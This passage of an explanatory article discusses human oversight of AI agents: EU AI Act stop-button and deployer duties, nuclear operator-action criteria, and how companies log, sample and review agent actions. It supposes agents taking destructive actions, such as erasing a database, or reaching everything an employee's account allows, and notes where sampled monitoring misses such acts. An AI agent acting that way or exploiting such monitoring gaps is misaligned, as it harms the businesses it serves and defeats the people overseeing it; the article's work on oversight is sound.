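Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could end up in the same position, because agents give them pause buttons and approval prompts but not enough information to use these controls well. They want companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility. An organisation could start by not holding anyone accountable for failures that its drills show they couldn't have stopped.

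Srikumar and Nguyen give a reason for an organisation to keep human monitors even where they are too slow. They argue that limits on what an agent can do work only against failures that someone predicted, while monitoring is meant to catch the rest. Their argument also covers automated monitoring, but it is stronger for people. A person who knows the business may notice that a payment is odd because the supplier went bankrupt last week, which no designer thought to check.

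*Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1976 nuclear engineering paper, separates the actions that a plant's design requires of its operators from unplanned ones that may help in unforeseen situations. Its time criteria apply only to the required actions. An organisation could make a similar distinction for the people who monitor its AI agents. It would welcome their help in catching unforeseen failures, but it would make sure that foreseeable failures are under control without them, and it would not blame them for any unforeseen failures they miss.

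The monitor still needs broad power to act on that judgement. A set of buttons for five known faults won't help with a sixth, but a general pause might.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies files isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself.

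The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. These people must also be able to intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The system must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

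The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

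Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a means of stopping the system, and Article 26 requires someone with the authority to use it. Neither sets a response time. A company could provide a working stop button and an authorised person who always presses it too late, and the text alone doesn't make clear whether regulators would accept that. The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system suggests that regulators shouldn't, and a nuclear regulator would ask to see measured response times.

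None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

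### The monitoring that doesn't exist yet

Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at Partnership on AI, and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that laws like this assume a monitoring infrastructure that companies don't have. The need for one is growing. They report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

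Recording everything is expensive, and the records are often split among several companies that don't share them. A bank's agent might use one company's model, another's identity checks and a third's credit data, so nobody has the complete history of a decision. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections built in from the start.

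Someone must also review the alerts. Cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and often miss the important ones. Alerts about AI agents can be harder to judge because they can require knowledge of more than software. For example, a reviewer must also understand lending to decide whether an agent had a defensible reason for rejecting a loan applicant.

Until shared standards exist, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor their riskiest agents most closely, rather than setting the level of monitoring by engineering budget. They point to Anthropic, which cut the extra computation needed for one of its safety filters from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

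In network security, companies may record only one packet of data in every thousand. This works well for spotting a pattern, such as a flood of traffic from one address, but it would almost certainly miss a single destructive act, such as an AI agent erasing a database with one command. Companies can sample the steps in which an agent only reads or summarises, but they should record every action that changes something.

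Sorting agents by risk has a weakness too. An agent that summarises meeting notes seems to need little monitoring, but if it runs on an employee's account, it may be able to reach everything the employee can. The company should therefore consider everything an agent is able to do, as well as its assigned task, when judging its risk.
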